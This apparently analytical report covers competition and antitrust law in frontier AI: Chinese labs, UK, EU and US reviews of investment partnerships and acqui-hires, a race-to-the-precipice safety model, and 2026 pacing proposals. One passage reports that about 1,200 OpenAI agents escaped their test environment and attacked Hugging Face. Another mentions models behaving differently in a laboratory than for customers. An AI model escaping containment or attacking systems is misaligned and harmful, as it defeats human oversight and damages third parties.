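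Companies with a cloud business have less reason to give their best models away. ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed, and Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen without weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Xiaomi is an exception among the platform companies because it publishes its MiMo models.

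Ding and Anderson connect Alibaba's decision to government concern about hackers using open models. The timing fits, because the October draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. But Alibaba had already kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed in the spring, so commercial reasons probably mattered too. The same concern about hacking led Tencent and Moonshot to weaken the offensive cyber skills of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release.

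### Whether Chinese firms check the American leaders

Chinese models limit what American labs can charge for work that an older model can do. Coinbase's savings and DeepSeek's large share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway are good evidence of this. A customer can threaten to switch even if it never does, so the Chinese firms' sales may understate the pressure on prices.

Those sales are still small. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot had combined annual recurring revenue of about $3.4 billion between late August and early October 2026. Anthropic's revenue run rate alone was $81 billion at the end of October, about 24 times as much. DeepSeek and the platform companies would add to the Chinese total, but they publish no comparable figures for model sales.

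The check could also weaken in 2027. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the leader at release. If Moonshot's next models are too, Moonshot would be up to 11 months behind just before each new release on a six-month cycle, and up to 17 months behind on a twelve-month cycle. The longer cycle would give American labs more time to charge high prices for capabilities that only they offer.

The US and Chinese governments can both interfere with this competition. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, which could end its talks with American cloud providers. The Chinese ministries could use the new licences to delay the release of a large open model. Weights that people have already downloaded would keep working, but they lose value as better models come out.

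### One market or two

The Chinese and American AI markets are only partly separate. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, and the registration rules there would make it hard for them to start. But Chinese developers can reach customers abroad. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside China in the first nine months of 2025, and American companies can get Chinese open-weight models without going through a sales office.

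Chinese customers therefore choose among Chinese developers, while American customers can choose developers from either country. Excluding Chinese models from the American market would overstate its concentration, particularly when share is measured in tokens, and including American models in the Chinese market would understate concentration there.

Evidence on concentration inside China is limited. The research firm IDC estimated that ByteDance's cloud handled 49% of the tokens that public clouds processed for customers in the first half of 2025, and Alibaba's 27%. Those two shares alone give an HHI of at least 3,130, far above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. But Omdia, another research firm, counted revenue from AI cloud services and put Alibaba first. Both firms measured cloud companies, which host other developers' models alongside their own. Their figures also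 predate Kimi K3 and the fundraising of 2026.

At least eight of the nine Chinese developers released new large models in 2026 or were still cutting prices, which makes a monopoly unlikely for now. To determine reliably whether the Chinese market is highly concentrated, we would need each developer's domestic model revenue, but only Zhipu and MiniMax publish anything close to it.

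## How competition authorities have judged the deals

In March 2025 the British competition authority, the CMA, ended its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI after deciding that it had no power to review the deal. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) reported this as clearance, but the CMA had not judged whether the partnership harmed competition. An authority can judge harm only after it establishes that the law covers a deal (jurisdiction). Most inquiries into AI partnerships have ended at the jurisdiction stage, without a decision on harm.

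### How much influence each law requires

British merger law recognises three levels of control. An investor with most of the votes has a controlling interest. One that can determine the company's policy without a majority has de facto control. One that can affect policy but not decide it, for example by blocking a proposal, has material influence, the lowest level. Such influence can come from a supply contract as well as from votes, so it also covers some of what earlier sections called dependence. The CMA can review a deal in which an investor reaches one of these levels or moves up to a higher one.

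The deal must also be large enough in the UK. Under the rules in force in 2024, either the target needed UK sales of more than £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product there and the deal had to increase that share. The CMA normally has four months to act after the deal is completed or its main facts become known, whichever is later.

EU merger rules apply only if an investor gains lasting control, which the law defines as the possibility of exercising decisive influence. A veto over the budget or the choice of senior managers can be enough, but merely being able to sway decisions isn't.

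Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI met the British test of influence but not the European one. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that the partnership was set to avoid a formal EU investigation because it fell short of the definition of a takeover. The tests differ, so the two authorities could reach different results from the same facts.

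In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits buying shares or assets if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, whether or not the buyer gains control. Even a stake of a few per cent can be illegal if it gives the buyer a rival's secrets or less reason to compete, though the law exempts shares bought solely as an investment. In principle, an American authority could challenge Google's stake in Anthropic without showing that Google influences Anthropic's decisions.

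The authorities can sue over a deal even if the companies didn't have to notify them in advance. The duty to notify covers large purchases of voting shares, and generally leaves out non-voting shares and notes that haven't yet converted into voting shares. Amazon and Google hold their stakes in Anthropic through these instruments.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, even if no one can prove harm. It exempts companies whose competing sales are very small. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and co-founded Inflection, which also made a chatbot. Inflection probably sold too little for the ban to apply. It is also uncertain whether Section 8 covers a non-voting board observer, like the one Microsoft briefly had at OpenAI.

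### Five British decisions

The CMA has published the most detailed reasoning on these deals.

| Deal | Decision | Question that settled it | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Did Microsoft have material influence? | No, so no jurisdiction | Tiny potential stake; Mistral had other suppliers and outlets |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Had Microsoft acquired a business, and would this harm competition? | Jurisdiction, but no realistic prospect of substantial harm | Microsoft took over the team and its work, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
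| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Was the deal large enough in the UK? | No, so no jurisdiction | British sales and market shares were too low |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) and Anthropic | November 2024 | Did Google have material influence? | No, so no jurisdiction | Non-voting shares, no board seat and no other source of enough influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Had Microsoft moved up to de facto control? | No, so no jurisdiction | OpenAI still acted against Microsoft's interests |

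The Mistral case was the easiest to decide. Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds convertible into less than 1% of the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a computing or distribution contract can create material influence if the lab comes to depend on the supplier. Exclusivity would be evidence of such influence, as would a need for the supplier's consent to commercial decisions. But Mistral bought most of its computing elsewhere and could sell its models through other platforms.

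The CMA didn't say what share of a lab's computing one supplier can provide before the lab becomes dependent. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* warned that the CMA's reasoning might discourage investment. A fixed percentage would be easier to apply, but a lab that buys 60% of its computing from one cloud on a monthly contract may be less dependent than one that buys 30% under a ten-year commitment.

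Amazon and Google both had rights to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. According to the CMA's summary, Amazon also had the right to hear first about any potential change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer. This is firmer evidence than the FTC staff study gives, because the summary names the company that holds the right.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google's rights didn't give it material influence over Anthropic, partly because other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) leaves open whether Amazon has such influence, because Anthropic's UK business was too small for the deal to qualify for review. A lawyer can therefore cite only the Google decision as evidence of Anthropic's independence from an investor.

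Anthropic probably now meets the turnover threshold, which rose to £100 million in January 2025, or about 3% of the company's worldwide revenue for that year. A new case would still require a new gain of influence within the time limit, and the CMA would have to learn of the relevant rights. Google had held some of its rights under a side letter first signed in October 2022, but the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that the authority discovered them only in April 2024, during the Amazon inquiry.

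### Why Microsoft's influence over OpenAI escaped review

The CMA's merger staff didn't investigate Microsoft's first investment in 2019 because OpenAI wasn't selling anything in the UK. They looked again in early 2023 and concluded that Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019, so its level of control hadn't changed. By then the time limit for reviewing the original investment had passed. The CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

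Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 suggested that this might have happened. The CMA concluded from internal documents that Microsoft influenced those events but did not drive them. Microsoft had little direct contact with the board after the dismissal, and its job offers were only part of the pressure that brought Altman back.

Microsoft and OpenAI both gave the CMA self-interested accounts of their relationship. Microsoft admitted to material influence over OpenAI but denied any greater control. The admission carried little risk because the deadline for acting on it had passed. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024 it changed its position and gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its control over inputs that OpenAI considered critical. OpenAI was seeking more freedom from Microsoft at the time, so it had a reason to stress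 its dependence.

The CMA found mixed evidence on whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with another software company, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. Microsoft's control over computing had also limited OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies on other clouds. But OpenAI had found new investors and suppliers and competed with Microsoft for customers. The CMA called Microsoft's influence "high" but didn't think Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy.

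The CMA asked for comments in December 2023 but formally launched its inquiry only on 4 March 2025, a day before its decision (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*). Six weeks earlier, Microsoft had relaxed its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and the CMA gave that change particular weight. It might have reached the opposite decision under the old terms.

The change in the contract is enough to explain the decision. Critics thought government pressure to promote economic growth may have guided it, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Their suspicion was understandable, because ministers had replaced the CMA's chair in January 2025 with a former head of Amazon's British business, but they had no direct evidence of interference.

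The decision states that it does not rule out competition concerns about the partnership. Of the five decisions, only the one on Inflection reaches a conclusion about harm, and that conclusion concerns Microsoft absorbing a small rival. None of the five establishes whether a large cloud company's investment in a leading lab raises prices, slows innovation or deprives other labs of computing power.

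### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two co-founders, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, but did not buy the company. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. Inflection kept its name, its chatbot and ownership of its technology, and engineers who had moved to Microsoft helped keep the company running for a time.

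Five later deals followed a similar plan. The prices come from press reports or the companies.

| Start-up | Larger company | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (chatbot) | Microsoft | March 2024 | About $650 million |
| Adept (AI agents) | Amazon | June 2024 | Not published |
| Character.AI (chatbots) | Google | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion |
| Scale AI (training data) | Meta | June 2025 | $14.3 billion, for a 49% stake |
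| Windsurf (coding tool) | Google | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion |
| Groq (chips) | Nvidia | December 2025 | About $20 billion |

A company that hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology can avoid the American merger notification rules, because hiring people isn't a purchase of shares or assets. Taking a non-exclusive licence usually isn't either, since the start-up can keep using the technology and license it to others. Meta did buy shares in Scale AI, but they were non-voting, and the rules cover only voting shares.

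Microsoft told the CMA that it had acquired only "bare assets", the kind of staff and inputs any employer can find on the open market. It said that each employee had chosen to resign, that the offers didn't depend on how many people accepted, and that Inflection could still sell its technology. Microsoft also said it had no use for a second chatbot or for Inflection's users. These arguments are reasonable because a law that treated ordinary recruitment as a merger would make it harder for engineers to change jobs.

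British law defines an enterprise by its activities, and a team can carry those activities to a new employer by continuing the same work. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft gained more than it could have by recruiting people one at a time, because the team brought shared know-how, established projects and a plan for its products. Acquiring such a team may count as a merger even if the deal includes no licence to intellectual property.

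For the size test, the CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. It found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of British visits to chatbot websites, with Inflection contributing at most five percentage points. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI therefore helped bring the much smaller Inflection deal under review, even though the CMA never had the power to review that influence itself.

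The CMA cleared the deal on the merits because Inflection had few British users and had struggled to keep them. Rivals could also copy the emotional intelligence that Inflection promoted as its chatbot's main strength.

The European Commission and Germany's Federal Cartel Office also thought that the Inflection deal amounted to a merger, but neither could review it. Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to take the case, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves. In November 2024, the German office concluded that Inflection had too little business in Germany for the office to review the deal. For start-ups with few sales, the size thresholds have been a bigger obstacle to review than the definition of a merger.

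In the United States, according to press reports, the FTC looked into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept in 2024, and the Justice Department was examining Google's with Character.AI in 2025. In January 2026 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would check whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review. The deals are hard to undo afterwards because a court can cancel a licence but can't order engineers to return to their old employer.

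Inflection's weakness as a competitor is a poor basis for judging the later deals. Groq designed chips for running AI models, and Nvidia already had most of that market, so even a small rival might have mattered to competition. Scale AI sold training data to Meta's competitors, and OpenAI stopped working with it after its deal with Meta. An authority reviewing that deal would have to examine harm to Meta's rivals, a type of harm the Inflection decision did not consider.

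### Khan against Ferguson and Holyoak

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it published the staff study in January 2025, warned in the announcement that such partnerships can "create lock-in", deprive start-ups of key inputs and reveal sensitive information. Because companies were adopting AI so quickly, she wanted enforcers to guard against such strategies early.

Melissa Holyoak, a fellow Republican, joined Ferguson's dissent from the chapter on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson objected that staff had spent less than a year studying three partnerships, which was too little to support broad conclusions about the industry or even about those deals. He also pointed out that staff had excluded competitive effects from the study's scope. More broadly, he worried that early regulation could stifle AI or push its development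 abroad. He thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the large technology firms.

He still wanted the FTC to make sure that the firms didn't control AI innovators in order to blunt a competitive threat. Holyoak (2025) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the study left "no doubt" about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. She suggested that future work examine whether contracts between such companies contain terms that restrict users' speech. She cited no such term from the partnerships, so her suggestion was at least as speculative as the chapter she wanted to leave out.

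Ferguson was right that the study couldn't prove harm, but Khan made a more modest claim about what the partnerships can do. The later end of OpenAI's exclusivity suggests that a lab can get out of lock-in when it becomes valuable enough to bargain. That is less reassuring for a small lab, and it took OpenAI almost seven years.

*FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore, 2025) predicted closer scrutiny of AI under the new Republican majority, because both dissenters had criticised the large technology firms. The FTC did continue a broad investigation of Microsoft that had begun in late 2024. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the agency had sent legal demands to Microsoft's competitors, with questions about Microsoft's cloud, software licences and AI products.

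### Cloud investigations and newer powers

An inquiry into cloud computing doesn't require an acquisition, so it can cover conduct that merger law misses. It can examine the switching costs that tie labs and their customers to one supplier, including software licences that cost more on a rival's cloud.

In July 2025 the CMA completed an investigation of the British cloud market. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of customer spending and recommended considering both for "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules of conduct on them. In March 2026 the CMA announced that it would first investigate Microsoft's business software, including Copilot, starting in May.

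Apple and Google already have this status, and Cleary Gottlieb notes that they must now follow a separate mandatory merger regime in the UK. They can be required to report a deal when their holding reaches 15% of a company's shares or votes. Google's stake in Anthropic is capped at 14.99%, just below that level, although the cap may have another purpose. For other companies, planned reforms would tie the share-of-supply test more closely to the products that raise concern, which would limit the CMA's ability to use inventive calculations like the one in the Inflection case.

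Fortune reported in February 2024 that the European Commission had included Microsoft's deal with Mistral in a wider review of agreements between large technology firms and AI developers. In November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the most powerful platforms. It aimed to finish them in about a year.

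Germany can review investments that give the investor "competitively significant influence", a lower level of influence than the EU requires. But in November 2023 its cartel office found that it couldn't review Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft gained that influence in 2019. The office said it might look again if Microsoft's influence grew. The office has since placed Microsoft, like Amazon and Google, under special supervision, which lets it prohibit certain conduct without first proving dominance in each market.

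Japan's Fair Trade Commission suspected that Microsoft's licensing terms made rival clouds less attractive, and in February 2026 it inspected the company's Japanese offices for evidence. South Korea's competition authority published a study of generative AI and competition in December 2024, and India's followed in October 2025, but neither study ruled on a particular partnership. In 2024 India made material influence a form of control under its merger law, so a deal like Microsoft's with OpenAI could count as an acquisition of control if the lab did enough business in India.

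## Weighing the effects on safety and public oversight

Having more developers at the AI frontier may not improve safety, because each additional one could cause an accident and gives the others a reason to hurry. Competition authorities, by contrast, generally assume that the public gains from having more rivals.

### Why fewer developers might be safer

An authority with 40 expert inspectors can send 20 to each lab if there are two labs, but only five if there are eight. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios described it as an inquiry into safety. The agency would need to question only five companies to reach every American frontier developer.

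Agreements are also easier to police with fewer labs. If every lab inspects every other lab, two labs need two inspections and eight need 56. A lab with no close rival can also hold back a risky model for three months without losing many customers.

### How the race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument about pressure mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

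A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* measures how much the team minds losing. When µ is high, the teams' capabilities differ by more than a team can gain by dropping its precautions, so skill matters more than risk-taking.

Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

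*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least *en*, where *e* is the enmity and *n* is the number of teams, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), so halving the enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its precautions depend on its lead over the second team. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a level of precaution *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead is dangerous because a careless runner-up could overtake a careful leader. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks.

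The table gives the risk of disaster from these formulas for µ = 2 and *e* = 1. The values are illustrations, not forecasts.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Eight teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 33% | 75% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 78% |

The risk rises with the number of teams in every row, and it is lowest in every column when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. But with µ = 6, *e* = 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win a larger race. If the teams know everyone's capability, the same change raises the risk from 8% to 19%. Frontier developers can test each other's released models, so their situation is closer to the one where everyone's capability is known, though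 they can't see rivals' unreleased models.

### The assumptions behind the results

The model treats every precaution as a loss of speed, but some precautions make a better product, since a company won't pay for an agent that deletes its files. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in September 2026, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. He said labs have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers won't buy dangerous ones. This incentive works best for faults that customers notice, and does little about a model that behaves well for customers but badly in a laboratory.

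In the model, the race also happens only once and the winner takes everything. The lead among real developers has changed repeatedly, so a developer that comes second in one round loses much less than it would in the model. If AI systems begin to build their own successors, a lead could last longer and the model would be more realistic in this respect.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster hurts all the labs equally in the model. A lab that expected to pay for the damage itself would take more care. The model also ignores accidents caused by the losing labs. Including these accidents would strengthen the case for fewer labs, because an AI system from the fifth-place lab can still attack a computer network.

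Later papers disagree about whether fear of disaster can restrain the racers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players with enough to lose from coming second will race, however large the shared catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. The disagreement depends on whether rivals would respond to restraint, which the original model can't settle because its teams choose their precautions without negotiating.

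### What a few developers could do with their power

The model also leaves out what the winner does with a successful AI. Korinek and Vipra warn that concentration in AI could let a few firms accumulate power well beyond the market for models. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, who would be one of the beneficiaries, said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which he said had come about "almost by accident".

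Part of the labs' power is influence over rules, because regulators need technical advice and the labs employ many of the people who can give it. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral notes that a company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model can affect when a competitor's model reaches the market.

Several labs can also fail in the same way. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If a few firms with similar methods supply most users, one flaw can affect a large part of the economy at once. More developers would reduce this risk only if their methods differed, and a developer that trains its model on a leading model's answers may copy that model's weaknesses.

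Governments can become dependent on a lab as well. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Competition kept the Pentagon from depending on one supplier, but it also made Anthropic's refusal less effective as a limit on military use. If Anthropic had been the only lab, its managers could have set these limits for the whole government. A US national security memorandum now calls for models from several vendors, according to Fudan University.

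### What the labs agreed in 2026

In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Similarly, in the race model, a leader that knows its rivals' strength takes full precautions only when its lead is large enough.

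By June, Anthropic was offering to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic probably found the letter easier to endorse because it asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown.

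Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its practices.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but offered no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, while Mark Zuckerberg didn't endorse it.

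Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The third step therefore had little support from the two governments it needed most.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies also promised to meet to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary and establishes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" as the technology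 develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Every American frontier developer signed the accord within weeks, which was possible because there are so few of them. But none of the three Chinese frontier developers signed, the published commitments don't limit how fast anyone may build, and each company can choose its own auditor. The accord is good evidence that a few firms can agree quickly, but it gives little reason to think they will agree to terms that require sacrifice.

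Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn, but *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reports that labs have already held back some of the promised employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asked for a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing of the frontier. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

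### When competition law may forbid a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, a test called the rule of reason, but they condemn some agreements without applying it. A standard example is a deal between rivals to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could be treated the same way because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

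The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A signed commitment to stop carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.

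Verification and penalties make a pause more likely to work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A court might also reject the defence that the agreement was for safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding and said the ban protected the public from poor work. A lab that lost could owe three times the damage it caused.

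Some lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law already protects restrictions needed for a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the labs should have emphasised joint safety protocols, with any delay as a side effect. But even a safety standard can break the law if rivals agree not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they agreed to do no more on emissions than the law required.

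Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

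Lehane and Amodei can both be right because they were talking about different things. In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Labs can probably exchange warnings about a dangerous flaw today, but agreeing to delay their next models by six months carries much more legal risk.

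New general guidelines on collaboration between competitors could reduce the uncertainty. The agencies withdrew the old ones in December 2024 and began consulting on a replacement in February 2026, but had issued none by July. In the replacement, they could promise to weigh a safety pause under the rule of reason. The International Center for Law & Economics suggested a market-share threshold of 25% for research collaborations, but Anthropic alone would exceed it on Menlo's figures.

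Labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, but a federal promise not to sue wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. An existing law on joint research offers partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires labs to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying a legal duty isn't a conspiracy. He doubts that Congress will pass one soon.

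### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends rules to its own advantage. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He repeated the accusation on 13 September 2026 in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were a duopoly and could slow down without anyone's permission. He also called their evaluator, METR, too close to Anthropic's investors and staff, and said the two companies wanted a cartel and an approval process that would replace product liability.

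FTC chairman Ferguson shared the suspicion. In his personal opinion, companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller competitor, objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver". Ferguson's predecessor, Khan, also thought existing law was sufficient.

Sacks is right that a lab can slow down alone, since OpenAI paused some training without an exemption after the Hugging Face incident. But "duopoly" describes the two labs' share of business spending better than their technical lead, because several other labs are only months behind. A longer slowdown by the two leaders could let another lab take the lead, although labs that learn from the leaders would probably slow down too.

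The cost of compliance could protect incumbents. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it would be 20% of revenue for a lab with $1 billion a year. A smaller lab would need a smaller audit, but the cost probably wouldn't fall in proportion to revenue.

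The labs answer that the rules they want would spare small firms and leave their own liability intact. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in 2025 that simple transparency rules should have thresholds to protect start-ups. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that complying with a new AI law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. Both positions would cost Anthropic money, and Amodei's essay contradicts Sacks's claim about liability.

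Amodei's answer on the independence of evaluators is weaker. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative points out that Open Philanthropy helps fund it, and that the foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are a good reason to let someone other than the lab choose its evaluator, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

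Nobody outside the companies can determine their motives, and a proposal can both improve safety and benefit the company that makes it. It is easier to judge the text of a law, including which firms it exempts, who appoints the auditors, and whether it limits liability.

### Whether investors have affected safety decisions

The published accounts of the 2026 pacing debate cited here don't show an investor asking a lab to weaken a safeguard or hurry a release. That is weak evidence that investors held back, because these accounts concern executives, employees and officials, and an investor could make such a request in private. Altman's return in 2023 isn't a clear example of such pressure either, because the directors had not given a safety dispute as their reason for dismissing him.

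Investors and suppliers create incentives to move fast. Google can tie part of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic would still owe much of its computing bill if it delayed a model. Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to their companies among the legal risks of a pacing agreement, so shareholders might challenge a slowdown in court.

Financial pressure can also make labs more cautious. Bergmayer suggests that labs may be acting cautiously because they are unsure of the financial markets' support before they list their shares, and a serious accident would hurt investors too. Showing that an investor had changed a safety decision would require internal messages or board minutes linking the investor's request to a delayed test, a weaker safeguard or an earlier release. The FTC has the power to demand such documents.
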